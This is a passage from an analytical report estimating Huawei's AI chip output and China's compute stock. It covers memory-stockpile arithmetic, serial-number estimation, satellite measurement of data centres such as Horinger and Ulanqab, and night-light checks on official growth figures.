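Patel and colleagues say that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Neither chip figure allows for packaging losses, so both overstate the number of working chips.

### What is left of the foreign memory

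A stockpile only helps until the maker uses it up. Epoch AI estimated how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By then Huawei had made roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs with them, at an 80% yield:

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks used

The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

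This remainder is much less certain than the original stockpile, because a lower yield means both that Huawei has already used more memory and that what is left will make fewer chips. At a 70% yield, the same calculation gives 150,000 chips instead of 280,000, and at 90% it gives 410,000. If Huawei got all 13 million stacks, it gives 540,000 at an 80% yield.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It bases the smuggling estimate on the published revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, treating revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls this speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had already closed.

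### Processor dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei also stockpiled processor dies. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made about 2.9 million of them in violation of US export controls, with Sophgo, a Chinese firm, as the nominal customer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* converts these into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which would use every die:

800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2.9 million

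TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend that Patel and colleagues count in 2024 and 2025. They count 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, making both years' chips would have taken about 2.5 million dies at an 80% yield. Past Ascend production is therefore weak evidence of what SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes Huawei's dies, can produce. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the existing Ascends. One reason to think so is that the Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, is slower on paper than the 910C.

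Epoch AI's less drastic explanation is that Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950 so that more of them would work. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a bigger die is more likely to have one. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the share of larger dies that work at the same defect density is 0.7 raised to the ratio of the larger die's area to the phone chip's. That gives 18% for a 910C die and 35% for a 950 die.

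Even 18% would be enough for SMIC to outrun the memory supply. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's dies, of which about 14 would work. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If it gave Huawei a third of them,

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 14 dies ÷ 2 dies per chip ≈ 1.7 million pairs

CXMT's 2 million memory stacks would be enough for at most 250,000 chips. SMIC would have to produce far fewer usable dies than estimated before dies, rather than memory, limited chip production.

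Packaging capacity is harder to check, but Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because foreign chip companies have outsourced it there for decades. If packaging or dies ran short before memory did, the memory-based figures would still be upper limits.

### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while sources familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low. In the Epoch AI article *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) cited a Huawei target of 400,000. Epoch AI has since adopted a figure of 800,000.

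The memory stockpile supports the high figures. At an 80% yield, 200,000 910Cs would need only 2 million stacks, so Huawei would have left most of its foreign memory in storage during a year when customers wanted more chips than it could deliver. It might have had reasons to do that, such as saving memory for later chips, but using so little seems unlikely.

Huawei's revenue suggests the number is lower than 805,000. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives AI chip revenue of $7.5 billion for 2025, or about $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000. Blablová and Rahman give a price of about $16,000 for a 910B, and a 910C has twice the silicon. At $16,000 per chip, $7.5 billion would pay for about 470,000 chips. Huawei may have given large discounts or kept many chips for its own cloud business, which would bring in no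 chip revenue, but the true number could easily be well below 800,000.

If Huawei made only half as many 910Cs in 2025 as Patel and colleagues think, China would have about 250,000 fewer H100e, a reduction of roughly a seventh from the compute stock that ChinaTalk's figures imply.

### Forecasts and evidence for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on matching each chip to a source of memory. Each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 H100 equivalents and each 910C as 0.77.

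| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e.

Half of the chips need no HBM, which is how Huawei got around the production limit that analysts had calculated in 2025. Patel and colleagues had predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. They considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference. Huawei used it anyway in the 950PR, a chip designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory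 traffic. The 950PR's memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's, a loss that H100e figures do not reflect. A production limit calculated from the supply of one input can therefore be too low if the maker changes the chip's design to need less of that input.

The same substitution explains most of the disagreement between Epoch AI and Erich Grunewald, who expected Huawei's domestic production to supply about a quarter of the compute China would acquire in 2026. His forecast works out to about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's two rows for the 950DT, the chips with new HBM, total only 161,000 H100e, so the two forecasts differ mainly over the slower-memory chips and the leftover stockpile.

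The figure of 750,000 for the 950PR is a company plan. RTHK (2026) attributes it to two insiders, who expected full shipments only in the second half of the year. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports an earlier plan for 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across all Ascend chips. The 1.6 million figure counts dies, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Since the 910C and the 950 each have two dies, 1.6 million dies are enough for about 800,000 chips.

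The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate now looks to be the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI was already cautious about these, treating a forecast of CXMT's 2026 capacity as the level it would reach only in December and allowing five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together these adjustments cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. But CXMT is further behind than Epoch AI assumed. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical barriers and requirements to use local suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that only 20–30% of CXMT's newest HBM worked, against about 70% at the Korean market leader SK Hynix, and that limited production was still up to two months away. An estimator who knew CXMT's wafer count but assumed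 SK Hynix's yield would overestimate CXMT's output almost threefold.

A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, though Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the supplier. Either Huawei is shipping small quantities, or some of the memory comes from abroad or from a production line that outsiders have missed. Without the 240,000 chips, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.26 million chips and about 760,000 H100e.

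Prices also suggest that memory is the limiting input, because buyers bid up whichever input is scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Popa reports that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the smugglers' distributors charged $45 per gigabyte instead of the $15 that Epoch AI assumes, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and the estimate in the last row of the table would fall from 80,000 chips to 27,000.

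Other Chinese chipmakers need the same memory. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million chips sold by these companies, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 470,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 200,000. That is nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but the chips are so much slower that they provide less than a quarter of domestic compute. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, expects all Chinese makers together to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million would be consistent with that forecast. However, DIGITIMES's growth rate of 136% implies that the whole industry shipped only 900,000 in 2025. If Huawei made 805,000 of those, its rivals made fewer than 100,000, which is hard to believe unless DIGITIMES excludes most of their chips as too slow.

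### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's share is therefore

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8%

From this, Epoch AI found that Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, or up to 6% at the extremes of its intervals. The result changes little across estimates of Huawei's output. Even McGuire's most aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, gives only about 4%, because Nvidia makes several times as many chips and each one is far faster.

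If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the gap would be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and that Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of nearly 200, compared with about 25 when the stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory are included.

Epoch AI also maintains a dataset that applies the input method in reverse. It starts with estimated chip sales and calculates how many processor wafers and how much packaging and HBM the chips must have used, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The dataset covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for 2024 and 2025, but not Huawei. To match supply with demand, Epoch AI counts processor wafers as used 12 weeks before a chip is sold, and packaging and HBM as used eight weeks before. It then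 subtracts these amounts from world supply.

HBM that known buyers' chips don't account for can reveal a hidden buyer. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies' chips left about 38% of the world's HBM unexplained, while Samsung was reportedly rushing stacks to China. But the remainder also includes memory that other chip designers bought, stock in warehouses and errors in the sales estimates. Epoch AI warns that estimates for single quarters are less reliable than those for whole years, so the 38% supports the idea of a stockpile but can't be used to measure its size.

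### Serial numbers on German tanks

During the Second World War, Allied economists used serial numbers to estimate German production without knowing the factories' inputs. German manufacturers stamped the numbers on tanks and their parts. From 1943, an economic warfare unit at the American embassy in London collected the numbers from captured tanks. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie described the results in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947).

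Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures five at random, numbered 23, 61, 88, 140 and 152. There must be at least 152 tanks. The five captured tanks leave 147 unseen numbers below 152, or an average of 29.4 per captured tank. The stretch of unseen numbers above 152 is probably about as long as that, so the estimate is 152 + 29.4 ≈ 181. In general, if the highest of k numbers is m, the estimated total is

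N = m + m/k − 1

With five tanks the 90% interval is wide, from 154 to 277, but it narrows quickly with more observations. With 100 randomly sampled serial numbers, there is a 95% chance that the true total is no more than about 3% above the highest one seen.

After the war, the Allies could compare their estimates of monthly tank production with the records of the German armaments ministry.

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
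| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The estimates from serial numbers were 39% too high in the first case and 10% and 4% too low in the others. Conventional intelligence estimates, which relied on spies, intercepted messages and prisoners, were four to eight times the true figures.

The analysts also used markings to estimate how many tanks Germany's wheel supply would allow it to build. Marks on the wheels of two captured tanks showed how many moulds were in use, and British wheel makers estimated how many wheels that many moulds could produce. This gave an estimate of 270 tanks for February 1944, compared with 276 in German records.

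### Whether chips could supply a sample

Serial numbers would be little use for estimating how many Nvidia chips have been smuggled. Nvidia's numbering covers its worldwide production, so a sample from Shanghai would yield an estimate of global output, which the company's accounts already show fairly well. Huawei's Ascend chips are a better target because Huawei makes them mostly for China and does not publish the total.

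Collecting serial numbers from Ascend chips would be difficult but perhaps possible. Foreign customs officers seize few Ascends, partly because American rules discourage anyone abroad from using them. However, second-hand dealers sometimes photograph the labels, and laboratories have bought Ascends to take apart. A customer who rents a whole server can often read its serial numbers with the manufacturer's software. Nobody seems to have published a production estimate based on these serial numbers.

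The observations would have to be independent. If someone photographs all 64 cards in one rack, the serial numbers may well be consecutive because the cards left the factory together. They would then be closer to a single observation than to 64 random draws, and an analyst who treated them as random draws would be far too confident in the estimate.

Selective exposure is more dangerous because collecting more data does not fix it. Suppose Huawei made 800,000 chips, numbered in order, but only the first 400,000 reached second-hand dealers, while the newer ones went to state laboratories. A sample of 200 labels from those dealers would give an estimate of about 400,000 with an apparent error of under 2%. An analyst could partly guard against this by dating the labels and estimating output only for the periods they cover.

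Numbering that starts somewhere other than 1 is easier to handle. The estimator can multiply the difference between the highest and lowest numbers by (k + 1) ÷ (k − 1) and subtract 1, which gives about 192 for the five tanks. If Huawei skipped blocks of numbers to make its output look larger, a big enough sample would show long gaps, although separate blocks for different factories would also leave such gaps.

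Random serial numbers would defeat the method. The company could keep a private list linking each number to a chip, and an estimator could not infer the total from the highest number. The estimator would have to rely on seeing the same chip twice, as in capture–recapture. With 500 random sightings from a million chips, the expected number of repeats is only about 0.12.

Even then, investigators could open the chips to learn who made the parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Taking apart a few dozen 950DTs from different buyers could show who makes the memory that Huawei sells under its own name, and so whether to attribute those chips to Chinese factories, the old stockpile or smuggling.

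## Measuring data centres from satellite images

Chips need a building with enough power and cooling, whoever made them and however their owner obtained them. They turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI uses satellite images of this equipment to estimate how much power a data centre can supply to its computers, and from that how many chips it could hold.

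### From fans to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most candidate sites come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other organisations' databases. If a report names only a county, the researchers search free satellite images for newly cleared land. They found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way and confirmed it by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

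A data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Chinese substations, unlike most American ones, are often inside a building, so an analyst has to recognise them by the cables coming out.

The researchers then buy sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, and count the cooling units and their fans. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water and has a few fans that can be several metres wide. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. From this it calculates the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone:

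IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Cooling also uses electricity, so Epoch AI calculates the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others.

The last step converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × 1.74)

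The factor of 1.74 covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the AI chips. Suppose a building has 40 chillers that can each remove 1.5 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. Its IT power is 40 × 1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 55 MW. If it is full of Nvidia B200s, which use up to 1.2 kW each, it holds

55,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) ≈ 26,000 chips

At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 66,000 H100e.

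Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a data centre, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from the owner and the opening date. It assumes a company installs chips about three months after buying them. For example, if a Microsoft data centre was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes the chips are B200s.

### How accurate the power estimates are

The power estimates have done fairly well where someone could check them. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

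144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

For other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's estimate of IT power with a reference figure, such as one estimated from a known number of chips. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figures. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

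Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. The researchers noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size, but they might well have missed an error of 50%.

Such mistakes are easier to catch with several independent sources. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. Some of these estimates came from direct reports of the site's power. Such sources are much harder to find in China, where an estimate may depend on the cooling equipment alone.

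Chinese cooling designs also differ from American ones. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab with a planned IT power of 800 MW, has no central chiller plant, and that this design is common in the region. An analyst who expects rows of chillers could badly underestimate such a site. Inner Mongolia's cool summers probably also lead to underestimates, because a cooling unit removes more heat when the air around it is colder.

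### Horinger and Ulanqab

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes the northern zone from its estimate because it has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power per rack as ordinary servers and so need more cooling, which makes the northern buildings unlikely to be full of AI chips. The model's estimate of the total IT power of the four finished buildings in the other zones is 286 MW.

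Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a much lower headline figure for the site, 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, because one of the four buildings had not opened and the other three may not be full. Local sources report that about 76% of racks in the wider Horinger development area are occupied, and Epoch AI applied that rate to each of Huawei's buildings. The same method would give about 107,000 H100e if all the racks in the three open buildings were occupied, and 53,000 if half were.

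Cottier and Bye guessed the chip types by comparing each building's opening date with estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. They also checked that Huawei had sold enough chips to fill the buildings. Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That makes the estimate possible, but half or twice as many chips would also be possible. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

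VNET, which rents out data centres, owns a campus in Ulanqab that may be larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e in four open buildings, rising to 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. The evidence for this site is weaker. Epoch AI assumes the chips are 910Cs and marks the likely owner, ByteDance, as speculative. It also assumes each building opened three months after its structure was finished, whereas at Horinger it had photographs of turning fans.

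The two campuses need different amounts of power for the same compute:

Horinger: 170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 H100e ≈ 2.1 kW per H100e

Ulanqab: 221,000 kW ÷ 123,000 H100e ≈ 1.8 kW per H100e

Horinger's few 910Bs explain little of the difference, because its newer buildings, which supposedly contain only 910Cs, also need about 2.1 kW per H100e. The servers at Ulanqab may be more efficient, or Epoch AI may have used different assumptions. Epoch AI also describes no discount for empty racks at Ulanqab. If it applied none, using Horinger's occupancy rate and power per H100e would reduce the Ulanqab estimate to about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger's. So it is hard to say which campus has more compute.

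Both are far smaller than the largest American sites. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which is about 18 times Horinger's compute but only seven times its power. The ratios differ because Colossus 2's chips use less power per unit of compute, so the site needs only 0.84 kW per H100e.

### What a wrong guess about the chips does to the estimate

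The same calculation for other sites shows how much the estimate for a 1 GW campus depends on its chips. The first five rows of the table use Epoch AI's figures for specific sites. The H20 row uses that chip's rated power of 400 watts and the factor of 1.74.

| Chips inside | Site | kW per H100e | H100e in 1 GW of IT power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Stargate Abilene | 0.81 | 1.24 million |
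| Amazon Trainium | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1.27 | 790,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | VNET Ulanqab | 1.8 | 560,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C and some 910B | Horinger, open buildings | 2.1 | 480,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Horinger, planned building | 3.6 | 270,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | None | 4.6 | 220,000 |

An analyst who mistook a campus of 910Cs for one of Blackwells would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6, a much bigger error than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for power. If the 1 GW is the power of the whole site, every figure in the last column falls by between 17% and 29%, so it matters whether the power a company announces is for the whole site.

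Newer chips usually do more computing per watt, but the Ascend 950 shows that an analyst cannot rely on this. Epoch AI expects Huawei's next building at Horinger to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. Google's Omaha site follows the usual pattern. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts it at 199,000 H100e and 237 MW now, and projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, so compute would more than quadruple while power rose by two-thirds.

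Estimates of chip supply can rule out some wrong guesses about which chips a site uses, but only for very large sites. A 1 GW campus of Blackwells in China would contain nearly twice the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in by the end of 2025. The same campus filled with H20s would need about 1.4 million of the roughly 1.5 million that Chinese firms bought. Either would be surprising. At Ulanqab's 221 MW, there would be enough of either chip to fill the buildings, with Blackwells providing about 270,000 H100e and H20s about 48,000 H100e. H20s are quite plausible if the tenant is ByteDance, since Chinese internet companies bought them legally.

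Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data centre or the power they use. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, cites their argument but responds that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and help check construction progress. It estimates 200 to 500 MW for the original Colossus site. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is too wide for the agreement to be much of a test of the method.

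### Whether a site is running

An empty hall looks the same from above as a full one, because builders install the cooling before the servers. Ordinary satellite photographs do give a few signs of activity. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured "ghosts" around the fans of several other towers. Ghosts appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade is in a different place in each. They show that a fan was turning, but not how much heat it was removing. An operator could also run the fans at little cost to make a half-empty site look busy.

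Faking a data centre's heat is expensive because it takes as much electricity as running the chips. Thermal images, which record infrared radiation, can show which cooling units are warm. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a site has opened. This is possible in Texas, but to fly a drone over Inner Mongolia, an analyst would need permission from the government whose figures they are trying to check.

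Thermal satellites can observe data centres without a state's permission. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, takes images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so one of Omaha's fans would be less than two pixels wide. That should be enough to tell a working row of cooling towers from an idle one. The Federation of American Scientists treats satellite heat measurements of data centres as a subject for future research. Converting them to megawatts will be hard because wind and other weather change surface temperatures, and a cooling tower releases much of its heat as vapour without getting very warm itself. Even a perfect heat measurement would show only the power in use and would not identify the chips using it, a limitation that electricity records would share.

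Full buildings also don't always run at full power. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. So a site that gives off three-quarters of the heat expected at full power could be three-quarters full, or full and running at a normal load. Repeated images would help, because a full site should sometimes get close to its maximum.

Images are better at checking claims about construction. The data-centre company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a new site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the builders had not finished the foundations by 3 April, and that the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it had moved the completion of an "initial project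 phase" to December 2026. An estimate based on the company's announcements would have included 100 MW of capacity that had not been built.

### How much of the world's compute the catalogue covers

The share of the world's AI compute covered by Epoch AI's catalogue has grown quickly. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI's estimate that the catalogue covered 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the figure was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December it had reached 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and Epoch AI now lists 99 sites. The interval is wide because both the compute at the sites and the world total are estimates.

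Most of the sites are in the United States, and coverage of China seems much thinner. Horinger and Ulanqab together have about 204,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the 2.2 million that China's industry ministry declared for June 2026. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and think only Ulanqab and a Huawei campus at Wuhu are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If so, most of China's compute is in smaller sites, and an analyst would need to find dozens of them to check the national total.

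Adding up the power capacity of every Chinese data centre gives only a very loose upper limit on the country's compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of this capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count, made for SemiAnalysis, comes to more than 24 GW across over 1,000 facilities. At 2 kW per H100e, that would be enough for 12 million H100e, more than five times what the ministry declared. But many of those buildings serve ordinary websites and businesses, and vacancy rates are high.

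### How small a site can be and still be visible

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI treaties, puts the practical limit of satellite detection at about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW. At that size the chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or chillers. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100e needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air conditioner.

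The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a small test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to identify data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

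The detection limit is a level of power, so its equivalent in H100e depends on the chips. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, a 10 MW site has fewer than 5,000 H100e. With Blackwells it has about 12,000, and the number will rise as chips become more efficient. China's own chips are easier to find than smuggled ones because they use more power per H100e. The industry ministry says that 52 facilities have more than 10,000 accelerator cards each. If those cards are 910Cs, satellites could probably detect most of the facilities, since 10,000 910Cs need about 15 MW.

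Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than searching a whole country for one. Suppose an analyst runs a program on images of 100,000 large industrial buildings, 100 of which are AI data centres. If the program wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, ten for every real site, and someone will have to check them all. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it may not be feasible to find even very large data centres from images alone without knowing roughly where to look.

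Some designs unintentionally hide the usual signs. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power per rack.

A state that wanted to hide a site could put the chips in a chemical works that already had cooling towers, or spread them thinly through ordinary data centres like those in Horinger's northern zone. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The number of chips unaccounted for limits how large a hidden cluster could be.

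Splitting the chips among small sites would be simpler. A hundred 5 MW sites filled with 910Cs would hold roughly 240,000 H100e, more than Horinger and Ulanqab combined. These sites would be poorly suited to training a large model but could serve one well.

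## Night lights and electricity as checks on official figures

Satellites can miss chips in small or disguised buildings, but those chips still need electricity, and power companies measure how much they deliver. Economists have long used electricity and other by-products of economic activity to test output figures they did not trust. A government can misreport growth more easily than it can change how many lamps its citizens switch on. If official output grows 10% a year for a decade while one of these proxies implies 3%, either the official figure is wrong or the economy has changed in a way that makes the proxy misleading. Much of the argument over these methods is about which has happened.

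### Averaging official growth with growth seen from space

The best-known proxy is light at night. US Air Force satellites built to photograph moonlit clouds also pick up the glow of towns. They observe every place on earth between 8:30 and 10 in the evening, and an archive going back to 1992 records the brightness of each patch of just under a square kilometre on a scale from 0 to 63. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compared these readings with the GDP of 188 countries and found that 10% more light went with about 3% more GDP.

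Light is a noisy measure of output. A new steelworks brightens the sky much more than a software company of the same value, and lamps stay on in a recession. Indonesia's output fell by 13% in the crisis of 1998, but its lights dimmed by only 6%. Henderson and colleagues therefore kept the official figure and averaged it with the one predicted from lights:

estimated growth = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

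The weight w depends on how large the errors in each figure tend to be:

w = V(lights) ÷ (V(lights) + V(official))

V is the variance of the errors, meaning their average squared size, so the less reliable figure gets less weight. For the 30 countries with the weakest statistical offices, the error variance of official growth from 1992–93 to 2005–06 was about 0.037. The variance for the lights prediction works out at 0.0347, which gives

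w = 0.0347 ÷ (0.0347 + 0.037) ≈ 0.48

Myanmar reported growth of 10.0% a year over the period, while its lights implied 3.3%. The combined estimate is

0.48 × 10.0 + 0.52 × 3.3 ≈ 6.5% a year

At that rate the economy grew 2.3-fold in 13 years, compared with 3.5-fold on the official figures. The correction can also raise a growth estimate. Burundi, which was at war for much of the period, reported that its economy had shrunk by 0.7% a year. Its lights implied growth of 2.9% a year, and the average of the two is growth of 1.1%.

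The weights depend on an assumption, because nobody can measure the errors directly without knowing true growth. Henderson and colleagues assumed that 90% of the variation in growth reported by countries with better statistics was real. If they had assumed 100%, the weight on official growth in countries with the worst statistics would have been 0.56, and Myanmar's estimated growth would have been 7.1%. With an assumption of 60%, the weight would have been 0.26 and the estimate 5.0%.

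The formula also treats errors in official figures as random, which fits mistakes by an understaffed statistics office better than deliberate falsification. If a government always adds five percentage points to its growth rate, the formula still gives the false figure nearly half the weight, so about half of the exaggeration remains in the estimate.

The light readings also have faults. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn that most of the satellites were not designed for economists, and that the data are least reliable for comparisons over time and for small or rural areas. City centres reach the top of the scale, so the data cannot show them getting brighter. Light also spills into neighbouring areas, and successive satellites differ in sensitivity. Regan (2025) compiled a series for 1992 to 2023 that adjusts for all of these problems. In several low-income settings it predicted local development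 better than the raw readings did.

### Whether autocracies claim more growth per unit of light

An analyst looking for deliberate exaggeration can test whether the gap between official growth and lights is larger where governments have more freedom to lie. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, did this by comparing democracies with autocracies. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and the measure of autocracy came from the political-freedom scores of the American organisation Freedom House. In simplified form, the equation is

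ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as a national habit of leaving street lamps on all night. The year effect removes changes that affect every country at once, such as a new satellite. The quantity of interest is c. If it is positive, the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in an autocracy than in a democracy.

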